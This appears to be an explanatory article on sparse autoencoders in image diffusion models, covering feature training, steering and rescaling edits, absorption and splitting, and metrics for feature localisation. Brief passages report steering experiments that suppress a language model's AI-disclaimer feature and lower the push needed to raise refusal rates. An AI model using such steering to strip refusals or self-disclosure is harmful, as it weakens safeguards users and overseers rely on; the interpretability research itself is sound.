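# Single-concept features in sparse autoencoders and the precision of edits to image generators

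## How a sparse autoencoder is attached to an image generator

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Interpretability researchers first used SAEs on language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in the hope that each learned direction would respond to only one. Since 2024, several groups have trained SAEs on text-to-image generators, where the effect of a direction is easy to see in the picture. For example, a researcher can strengthen or suppress the direction that seems to represent horses while the generator is running, then examine the result. If the direction represents only horses, the edit should change the horse without altering the meadow around it. How closely edits meet this standard depends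 on the generator, the autoencoder, and how the two are connected.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most recent text-to-image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers mix a random amount of noise into each of many captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it can predict the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise, and the program removes part of the predicted noise and passes the slightly cleaner result to the next step. The rough layout tends to appear in the early steps and texture in the late ones.

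The number of steps varies widely. In *SAeUron*, a paper on stopping a generator from depicting chosen objects and styles, Cywiński and Deja (2025) collected their data from the open model Stable Diffusion over 50 steps and ran their tests over 100. Engineers train "distilled" models, such as SDXL Turbo, to compress many steps into few, and these models can finish in a single step.

Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises the standard set-up, in which the denoiser takes as input the noisy latent image, the current step, and the prompt. A text encoder, which is a language network usually trained beforehand, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word.

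The denoiser itself is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image grid in stages, so that each position comes to summarise a larger area, and its second half enlarges the grid again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across from one half to the other. The prompt enters through cross-attention blocks at several stages. For an image position with vector $x$ and prompt vectors $p_1, \dots, p_n$, cross-attention computes

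$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{j} a_j V p_j, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(Qx)\cdot(Kp_j)}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $m$ is the length of the vector $Qx$. The weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to one. Each position thus takes in its own mixture of the words, and a position where a dog is forming can draw mostly on "dog". The same blocks usually contain self-attention too, which applies this formula with the other image positions in place of the words. Whatever changes at one place in the grid can therefore reach every other place.

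Guidance is usually switched on, so the program runs the U-Net twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and then pushes the prediction further in the direction the prompt moved it. An SAE inside the U-Net therefore has two streams of activations to process. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on only the prompted stream but applied it to both.

Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a visual token, and passes all the tokens through a long stack of similar blocks. The grid of tokens stays the same size throughout. Each block adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and researchers generally attach the SAE there. Some diffusion transformers still take in the prompt by cross-attention. Others, such as the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1,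 run text tokens through the stack alongside the visual ones. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1, mostly at a block halfway through the model's parameters. FLUX.1 has a slightly different training target, a velocity that carries noise towards an image, but it still turns noise into an image and produces activations on which an SAE can be trained.

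### One position, one vector

Here, an activation is the list of numbers that the generator computes for one image position, at one block, at one denoising step. At the block where Cywiński and Deja looked for objects, the feature map is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. One pass through the U-Net produces 256 activations at this block, and 50 steps produce 12,800.

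The SAE processes each vector separately, without information about its position in the grid. Each image therefore supplies many training examples, and each feature has an activation value at every position. A researcher can overlay these values on the finished picture as a heat map to see where the feature is active.

The choice of block matters because different blocks affect different parts of the image. Cywiński and Deja chose theirs by replacing one cross-attention block at a time with a function that passes its input through unchanged, then checking what the image lost. Without up.1.2, the artistic style disappeared almost entirely. Without up.1.1, objects were still visible but had deteriorated more than after the removal of any other block. The evidence for a "style block" is therefore much clearer than the evidence for an "object block". They trained one SAE at each block, and their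 released code gives the object block's full address as `unet.up_blocks.1.attentions.1`.

### The autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

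$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out column by column, the decoder is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the decoder direction of feature $i$. A feature consists of a number $z_i$, which measures how strongly it fires on the current activation, and a fixed vector $d_i$, which it contributes in proportion to $z_i$. Cywiński and Deja's SAEs each have 20,480 features, sixteen for every number in the activation, for a total of about 52 million weights in the two matrices. Each SAE is small enough to train on a single graphics card, in 28 hours for the object block and 59 for the style block.

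ReLU alone does not make $z$ very sparse. Most of the SAEs on image generators use a stricter rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big).$$

With $k = 32$, as in *SAeUron*, at most 32 of the 20,480 features are active at any one position. In training, *SAeUron* used a looser version, BatchTopK, which fixes the total for a whole batch of activations and lets individual activations use more or fewer than 32. A feature map averages 8,192 active features, or 32 for each of its 256 positions, but some maps used 5,103 and others used 11,276. Detailed parts of a picture used more features than plain backgrounds.

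Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a correction:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}.$$

The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ corrects for dead features, which have stopped activating. A feature that is never in the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and stays inactive. The auxiliary term scores a reconstruction that uses only dead features, so training can update them too. Cywiński and Deja counted a feature as dead after 10 million training samples without an activation, and weighted the term at $\alpha = 1/32$.

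That remedy was not enough on FLUX.1, where Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of their features died with or without an auxiliary loss. The features died because a few dozen directions in the generator's residual stream hold most of the variance, and the SAE mostly learned those. They then rotated the activations onto uncorrelated axes and rescaled every axis to equal variance before training, and the share of dead features fell below 30 percent. Yet even the nearly dead SAEs could explain over 60 percent of the variance. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers and likewise found that an SAE can reconstruct activations closely while much of its dictionary goes unused. A good reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts have a usable feature.

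Nothing in the loss refers to concepts. The SAE receives no labels, and a researcher names a feature "horse" or "watercolour" only after seeing where it fires. Sparsity makes it plausible that features will match things people have words for, since describing an activation with only a few features requires reusable ones, but it does not guarantee a match. One concept can be spread over several features, which is known as feature splitting.

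And the reconstruction is never exact. Cywiński and Deja's SAEs left 18.1 percent of the variance unexplained at the object block and 19.8 percent at the style block. Because variance is a squared quantity, the missing part is larger than it sounds: the typical error vector is more than 40 percent as long as the activation's typical deviation from its average. Call this error $e$, so that

$$x = \hat{x} + e .$$

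The term $e$ contains everything the generator had stored at that position but the SAE failed to capture, and the two ways of intervening can treat it quite differently.

### Adding a direction

The simpler intervention leaves the generator's own activation in place and adds a multiple of a decoder direction to it:

$$x' = x + s\, d_i .$$

The number $s$ is the steering strength. A positive value should add the concept to the picture, and a negative value should remove it. Since $x$ already contains the reconstruction error $e$, steering leaves that error unchanged. The encoder is needed only if the researcher uses it to decide where to apply the change. At $s = 0$, the generator behaves exactly as it would without an SAE.

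Somebody has to choose $s$, and the sensible size depends on how long the activations are to begin with, which differs between blocks and between steps. Xu and colleagues handle this by measuring the strength against the generator's own scale. Their update for token $p$ at step $t$ is

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat{u}_i ,$$

where $h$ is the residual-stream activation, $\hat{u}_i$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and $R(t)$ is the root-mean-square length of ordinary activations at that block and step. A setting of $\rho = 0.15$ then means a push of 15 percent of a typical activation's length. The mask $M_p$ is 1 for tokens on the object to be edited and 0 elsewhere, so the direct change stays inside the dress, say, when the request is for a red dress. If the SAE was trained on normalised activations, its directions live in the normalised coordinates, and the researchers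 have to adjust them first. For one common normalisation they subtract the direction's average across channels before scaling it.

Shabalin and colleagues added an unscaled decoder direction to a rectangle of positions in FLUX.1. In their published examples, they steered only during the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering at all seven left visible artefacts. To check their style features, Cywiński and Deja gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt, added the directions they had picked for a style such as pastel, and got pictures in that style.

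### Rescaling a feature

The other intervention works on the list $z$. The program encodes the activation, multiplies the chosen feature's value by some factor, decodes the altered list, and hands the result to the next block. This is how *SAeUron* erases a concept. For each feature $i$ that the authors had linked to the unwanted concept, the new value is

$$z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i\, z_i \quad \text{wherever } z_i \text{ exceeds the feature's average on a validation set,}$$

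and every other value stays as it was. Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean activation on examples of the concept and $\gamma$ is a negative multiplier. Suppose a feature fires at 2, its mean on the concept is 0.5, and $\gamma$ is −20. The new value is −20. Setting the feature to zero would merely have deleted its term from the sum, whereas this drives the activation a long way in the opposite direction, to a value that an encoder ending in ReLU can never produce. The multipliers that Cywiński and Deja settled on for objects ran from −5 to −30.

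What becomes of the error depends on whether the program adds it back after decoding. If it does, the result is

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + e = x + \sum_i (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i ,$$

which is addition again, with a strength that varies from place to place according to how strongly the feature fired there. In the example the shift is −22 times the decoder direction, and at a position where the feature was silent there is no shift at all. If the program passes on the bare reconstruction, the result is $x' = x - e + \sum_i (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i$, and every position loses whatever the SAE had failed to capture, including positions with no trace of the concept. Some damage to the picture would then come from the SAE's poor copy and have nothing to do with the feature.

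It is unclear whether *SAeUron* keeps the error term or replaces the activation with its reconstruction. Cywiński and Deja state that they preserve the error term, but their pseudocode cannot be right as printed, because it adds the difference between the old and new feature lists, which have 20,480 entries, to an activation with 1,280. Presumably they meant $x - \hat{x}$. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method as replacing the activation with its reconstruction, and its formula has no error term. The discrepancy matters for explaining why rescaling spoils pictures, since the two versions would spoil them for different reasons. Work on language models is more explicit. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets a feature to a chosen value instead of multiplying it, decodes, and then adds the error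 term $e$ back.

### Why a sum promises precise edits

The case for editing through an SAE is that its decoder adds together a separate contribution from each feature, so changing $z_i$ leaves the contributions of all the other features at that position unchanged. Cywiński and Deja trace the idea to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 proposed converting a model into a sum of separate terms, so that making it forget something would only require blocking the right ones. An SAE provides such a sum for a generator that wasn't designed to have one, without changing the generator's weights.

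That guarantee covers one block at one step. The later blocks are not additive, attention carries the change to other positions, and the next denoising step starts from an image that is already different. Shabalin and colleagues found that adding the same vector for an anime-style feature altered the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but had no effect with a prompt like "A person". Experiments therefore have to test the hope that changing a term in the sum that holds a single concept will change only that concept in the picture.

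## What it means for a feature to be localised to one concept

A feature can "hold a single concept" in more than one sense. The four properties that matter for editing are selectivity, centralisation, spatial localisation and effect locality. Authors often use one word, usually "monosemantic" or "interpretable", for several of these, so readers can easily mistake a result about one property for evidence of the others.

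### Four properties

Selectivity is the degree to which a feature fires for only one concept, and a perfectly selective feature is called "monosemantic". A feature that fires on both horses and brick walls has low selectivity. One that fires only on white horses is highly selective for "horse" because it fires only on parts of horses, even though it misses most horses. In classification terms, selectivity corresponds to precision (the share of firings that are correct), not recall (the share of horses that the feature detects).

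Centralisation is the degree to which one feature represents a concept, rather than several sharing it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, in which one feature fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with an uppercase "L". Both are selective for the letter, but neither represents it alone. Conversely, if a single feature fires on all dogs and all cats, and no other feature fires on dogs, then "dog" is centralised in a feature that isn't selective for it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, draw the same distinction for image generators and train features to be both selective and centralised.

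Spatial localisation is the degree to which a feature fires only at the image positions where its concept appears. A feature can be poorly localised even when it seems perfectly selective. Self-attention copies information between positions, so the activations in the sky may contain traces of the horse below. A feature could therefore fire all over the sky in every picture that contains a horse, and in no other picture. A researcher who checked only which pictures activated the feature would call it a horse feature, and would have to look at the heat map to see that it fires in the wrong place.

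Effect locality is the degree to which changing a feature alters the intended concept and leaves the rest of the image as it was. The rest includes the surroundings, such as the meadow around a horse, and other attributes of the same object, such as the horse's colour and pose. Xu and colleagues score the change inside the edited object separately from the preservation of everything outside it, since a direction can do well on one and badly on the other. A feature might fire on every horse, only on horses and only at their positions, yet suppressing it might turn the meadow brown or have no effect on the image.

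### Firing and writing

Selectivity, centralisation and spatial localisation all describe when and where features fire, as measured by the activation values $z_i$ that the encoder computes. The effect of an edit depends on the decoder direction $d_i$, a separate vector that the SAE learns, and on how the later blocks of the generator process that vector.

Training links when a feature fires to the direction it adds. Whenever the feature fires, its direction has to help rebuild the activation, so a feature that fires on horses will have a direction that is common in activations at horses. But those activations also contain whatever usually accompanies a horse, and some of that can end up in the direction. The SAE's training loss is also computed from the reconstructed activation without running the rest of the generator, so it doesn't measure what the direction does to a picture.

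The clearest evidence that what a feature fires on can differ from what it writes to the output comes from language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words that its decoder direction most promotes. They found these words by multiplying the direction by the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are among these 20. For the output score, they strengthened the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce one of the 20 words.

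In one study, researchers gave an input score and an output score to 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Most features had one high score and one near zero, or two low ones. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and almost no influence on the output, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One feature from an early layer fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect until the strength was so high that the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from a late layer promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

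Arad and colleagues then discarded the features with low output scores before steering, and report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The filter accounts for only part of that gain. In their own runs on Gemma-2-9B without any filter, SAE steering already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 originally published with AxBench. The strictest filter raised their scores to 0.546 and 0.470. Choosing features by output score, which ignores when a feature fires, therefore nearly doubled their own baseline at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31.

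Other studies of language models also found that firing is a weak guide to steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They rated each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could describe its features and then predict where they would fire. SAEs with higher ratings were somewhat better for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.30 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings). Once they selected the features with the most influence on the output, the correlation fell to about zero. It was stronger, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per word. Most SAEs on image generators are at least that sparse, so firing may be a better guide to steering there, although the 0.54 figure rests on only 15 SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature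 Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

The gap between what a feature fires on and what it affects may well be smaller in vision. A language model reads one word and predicts the next, so a late feature may well fire on the word before the one it promotes, and this alone would give it a low input score. A feature in an image generator fires on a patch and writes to the same patch. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports a case in which the two roles match. It edited camera images by turning a green light red, or by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which SAE features in the driving model changed. Strengthening the features that had responded most tended to make the model brake harder. What a feature fires on can therefore predict its effect,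 but this has to be tested for the features and model in question.

### A label may hold at only one strength

Researchers usually name a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, then steer with it at one typical strength to confirm the name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this check is too narrow. They varied the strength from strongly negative to strongly positive and also tried several features together.

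Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's clearest case is a feature of Gemma-2-2B whose top examples are disclaimers in which the model points out that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. Without steering, 97 percent of answers to questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" contained a disclaimer. At a strength of −200, about a quarter of the typical length of an activation, the share fell to 61 percent. If the feature controlled only disclaimers, the answers should have otherwise stayed the same. Instead, all 36 answers at that strength used a collective "we", up from 6 percent without steering. The text was as varied and fluent as before, so the change was not a breakdown. The label "AI disclaimer" described the conditions under which the feature normally fires, which they call an activation regime, rather than what the direction controls.

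The same researchers found a similar switch in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, where a contemplative voice replaced the disclaimers, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. They screened the 50 top-ranked features in that model and found no other coherent switch. Such features exist, but nobody knows how common they are. An equivalent feature in an image generator would fire only on dogs, but suppressing it to get an empty lawn would turn the dog into a fox.

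### When two directions overlap

An SAE has many more features than its activations have dimensions, so its decoder directions can't all be at right angles. Some overlap is unavoidable, and its effect on an edit is easy to calculate. Suppose that the directions for "dog" and "cat" both have length one and that their cosine is 0.6. At some position the activation is exactly twice the dog direction, so the dog feature fires at 2 and the cat feature at 0. The component of this activation along the cat direction is nevertheless

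$$x \cdot d_{\text{cat}} = 2\,(d_{\text{dog}} \cdot d_{\text{cat}}) = 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2 .$$

Now multiply the dog feature by −1. Its value goes from 2 to −2, which amounts to adding −4 times the dog direction, and the component along the cat direction becomes

$$x' \cdot d_{\text{cat}} = 1.2 - 4 \times 0.6 = -1.2 .$$

The edit has unintentionally moved the activation by 2.4 along the cat feature's direction. If the two features' directions were orthogonal, this component would be 0 before and after the edit. The cat feature's entry in the list $z$ is 0 throughout, so a researcher who looks only at the list would see no change to "cat". Changing one entry in $z$ can still move the activation along the directions of other features, even though their entries stay the same.

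*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that adding $\alpha$ times one unit direction moves the activation along another by $\alpha$ times the cosine between them. The paper tests whether this geometry predicts how hard a feature must be pushed to raise a language model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours generally needed a smaller push, presumably because the push also moved the activation along neighbouring directions that promote refusal. The rank correlation was −0.55 in the best condition, on Gemma-2-9B, and between −0.16 and −0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B. Geometry could roughly order the features but not predict the strength each one needed. The study did not measure side effects, so it does not show whether features with many close neighbours also do more collateral damage.

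The angle between two decoder directions is not enough to predict an edit's visible result, because later blocks do not have to read the activation along decoder directions. In a two-dimensional version of the example, the dog direction is $(1, 0)$, the cat direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the edit moves the activation from $(2, 0)$ to $(-2, 0)$. A later unit that takes the dot product of the activation with the cat direction goes from 1.2 to −1.2. Another unit might use the vector $(0, 1.25)$ instead. That unit is also a good cat detector, since it gives 1 for a pure cat direction and 0 for a pure dog direction, but its output is 0 both before and after the edit.

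Thresholds add to the uncertainty. A unit that takes the dot product with the cat direction but responds only above 1.5 would not respond in either case. That would also explain how the generator could draw a dog with no trace of cat from an activation with a cat component of 1.2. On the other hand, an activation that points directly away from "dog" may be unlike anything the generator produces on its own, so even an edit with no overlap could give strange results.

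In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments on Qwen, disturbances that changed the length and angle of the activations by the same amount had different effects on the output. They compared suppressing one feature, suppressing three features at half the strength, and adding a random direction. All three made the activations about 1.5 times as long and gave them a cosine of 0.64 to the originals. When asked for a tomato soup recipe, the model with three suppressed features filled parts of it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in 4 of 12 attempts, compared with 2 of 400 with random directions. The three features were nearly orthogonal, and suppressing any one of them at the same strength left the recipe intact. The effects of orthogonal directions can therefore still depend on each other, apparently because the model compensates for the loss of one with the other two.

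### Why training does not guarantee localisation

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well with features that lack one or more of the four properties. The best-known failure is feature splitting, as with the two features for the letter L. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, so a researcher who enlarges it to gain selectivity may lose centralisation. Chanin and colleagues point out that splitting is not always a problem for someone who only wants to understand a network, because both halves are easy to recognise. It matters more for editing, because if one feature covers the heads of dogs and another covers their bodies, suppressing only one of them leaves the other part in the image.

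Chanin and colleagues discovered a less obvious failure, which they call feature absorption. It arises when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a faithful SAE would fire two features on it, one for each concept. But the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with only one active feature, by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" feature. The "starts with S" feature then no longer fires on that word.

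Absorption can lower the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be orthogonal unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the training loss penalises the sum of the feature activations, as it does for many SAEs on language models. The word "short" produces the activation $f_0 + f_1$. With one feature for each vector, both fire at 1 and the penalty is 2. With a single feature whose unit direction is $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, it fires at $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty is about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the second. Training a TopK autoencoder similarly favours absorption, because it frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

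Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, but the other two concepts were unaffected. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they examined. In one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the "starts with S" feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction overlaps with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, switching off that feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

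With absorption, a feature can fire for one concept but write two, as the "short" feature does. By analogy, an SAE on an image generator could learn an "animal" feature that fires on every animal except dogs, and a "dog" feature that writes both "dog" and "animal". Suppressing the "animal" feature would then leave dogs in place, even though its heat maps on cats and horses had looked perfect.

Images pose an additional problem because a concept usually covers many neighbouring patches and the SAE processes each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) traces part of the fragmentation of visual features to this set-up. The loss is a sum over patches. Randomly shuffling the patches of every picture would change neither the features each patch gets nor the total, so the loss does not depend on whether a feature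 covers a whole dog or scattered bits of it. In statistical terms, ordinary training finds the most probable feature values on the assumption that the concepts in neighbouring patches are independent. Natural images violate that assumption, and so do their activations. In the paper's experiments, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than randomly chosen patches from the same picture did.

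The shuffling argument proves only that the loss does not penalise fragmentation. Each activation already contains information about its surroundings, so an SAE might learn coherent features anyway. To test whether the assumption is harmful, Mencattini and colleagues built an SAE that splits its features into two groups. One group describes local detail, and the other describes what a patch shares with its neighbours. The loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the second group. On artificial data with known concepts, the new version recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. Recovery was worse when the groups were kept but the spatial penalty was removed, so the split alone did not produce the gain.

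They also trained both versions on DINOv2, a network from Meta that analyses images. For each kind of object or surface, they measured how well the best feature picked out the right patches, as a percentage of what a classifier trained with labels could do. With TopK, the score rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, but the reconstruction was less accurate, mostly in fine detail. DINOv2 doesn't generate images, and fine detail may matter more in a network that does, so the result may not hold for Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1.

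How much fragmentation harms an edit depends on the type of intervention. Rescaling acts only where a feature fires, so the edit misses any part of the dog that falls in a hole in the heat map. Xu and colleagues instead add the feature's direction across a mask, which also covers the holes. For their method, having the right direction matters more than having a feature that fires across the whole dog.

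### Whether "one concept" is well defined

An activation on a dog's flank could be an example of "animal", "dog" or "fur", since every dog is an animal and most have fur, as cats and bears do. Whether a feature that fires on the flank appears selective for dogs depends on the pictures used to test it. If the comparison pictures show only cars and buildings, features for all three concepts would pass as dog features. Adding pictures of cats would show that the fur feature isn't specific to dogs. Distinguishing a dog feature from one that needs both dog and fur would require a picture of a hairless dog.

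Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give evidence that SAE features are not always the smallest units that a network uses. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one and found that many directions break down further. The direction of an "Einstein" feature in GPT-2, for example, is roughly a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". That feature could fire for Einstein alone and still add several concepts that apply to other people, though the evidence for this comes from decomposing the direction, not from steering with it.

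Leask and colleagues explain why a larger dictionary does not lead to simpler units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, only one of which fires. The second solution is sparser, so training favours it whenever the dictionary has room, even though "blue square" is a more complex concept than "blue" or "square". In their experiments, the larger SAEs also contained some features for information that the smaller ones had missed entirely. They conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general and recommend trying several for each task.

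In editing, the concept also depends on the task. "Remove the dog from the lawn" can mean that the lawn should be empty or that another animal should take the dog's place. A direction that writes both "dog" and "animal" suits the first edit, which removes both concepts, but is a poor choice for the second, which keeps "animal". The same feature can therefore have good or bad effect locality depending on what the user wants to keep. A test of precision has to name both the concept to change and the concepts to preserve. Xu and colleagues do this in part when they search for a feature that distinguishes "red dress" from "dress".

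## How localisation and edit precision are measured

Researchers test selectivity, centralisation and spatial localisation by recording when and where features fire. To test effect locality, they have to change a feature and examine the resulting image.

### Comparing images with and without the concept

Cywiński and Deja needed a way to find the few features that belong to a concept such as "horse" among 20,480 unlabelled ones. They recorded the SAE's activations on one set of images with the concept, $D_c$, and another set without it, $D_{\neg c}$. They then gave each feature $i$ an importance score at each denoising step $t$:

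$$\mathrm{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c) + \delta} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c}) + \delta}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a feature's mean activation on a set, the sums run over all features, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activation in that set, so the score is its share on concept images minus its share on the other images.

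Suppose the mean activations of all features add up to 40 on both the horse images and the other images. A feature that averages 2 on horse images and 0.4 on the others has shares of 5 percent and 1 percent, so it scores 0.04. If four features divided the same activity evenly, each would average 0.5 and 0.1 and score 0.01. These four features are as selective as the single one, since each fires five times as strongly on horse images as on the others. The importance score therefore depends on both selectivity and centralisation, and a low score can mean either that the feature also fires on other images or that the concept is split across several features.

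The subtraction can also hide poor selectivity. A feature that averages 10 on horse images and 8.4 on the others fires almost as strongly without a horse, but it also scores 0.04 because its shares are 25 percent and 21 percent. The score uses averages over all image positions, so it doesn't depend on where a feature fires, and concepts that cover only a few patches tend to score low. Cywiński and Deja select the features that score above a chosen percentile. Some feature always ranks highest, so this rule selects one even when the SAE has learned nothing about the concept.

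To check their selection, they trained a classifier to recognise the object from the selected features alone. It gives an image the most common label among the five images with the most similar feature activations. The activations came from the U-Net's run without the prompt, so the text could affect them only through the partly formed picture. With an average of 1.9 features per object, the classifier was accurate at most denoising steps. But an equal number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing, so accuracy above chance is weak evidence that a selection is good unless it also clearly exceeds the accuracy of random features.

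Even then, the test measures how selective the features are as a set, not individually. A feature that fires on both horses and cats can help the classifier if another feature fires only on cats. Cywiński and Deja also ran the classifier on the same dataset they had used to calculate the importance scores, which may have made their selection look better than it would on new images.

To measure spatial localisation, they used heat maps. They scaled each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1 and laid them over the generator's current estimate of the finished picture. In their examples, features for butterflies were active on the butterfly in every style, and features for a brick style were active on the brick pattern but not on the object in front of it. Because of the scaling, a feature that barely fires can produce as bright a spot as one that fires strongly. A few chosen pictures also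 give no error rate. A stricter test would use a segmentation model to outline the object in many pictures and report how much of the firing falls inside the outline. Heat maps also cannot separate two properties that occupy the same patches, such as the colour and texture of a horse's coat.

### Scoring selectivity without labels

The importance score requires someone to name the concept first. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a MonoSemanticity score that can rate every feature in a dictionary without a list of concepts. They start from the idea that the images that activate a selective feature should resemble one another. A separate network, DINOv2 in their main experiments, turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The feature's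 activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, is $\tilde a_n$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

This formula follows their description in words. Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but they can't have computed the scores that way, because a feature that fires on one image in a hundred would score at most about 0.0001, and they report scores of up to 1.00.

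For example, suppose a feature fires at 1 on two pictures of parrots, at 0.5 on a picture of a phone, and at 0 on everything else. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the phone. The parrot pair gets a weight of 1 and each parrot-phone pair gets 0.5, so the score is $(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45$. If the feature fired at only 0.1 on the phone, the score would rise to 0.68.

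Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement in 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each question showed the images that most strongly activated each of two features and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority of the three answers to each question matched the score 79.0 percent of the time. Agreement was 55.7 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and 93.5 percent when they differed by more than 0.8. A small difference in score is therefore weak evidence that people would find one feature more focused than another. Participants saw only the strongest examples, so their answers can't confirm that a feature is inactive on unrelated images.

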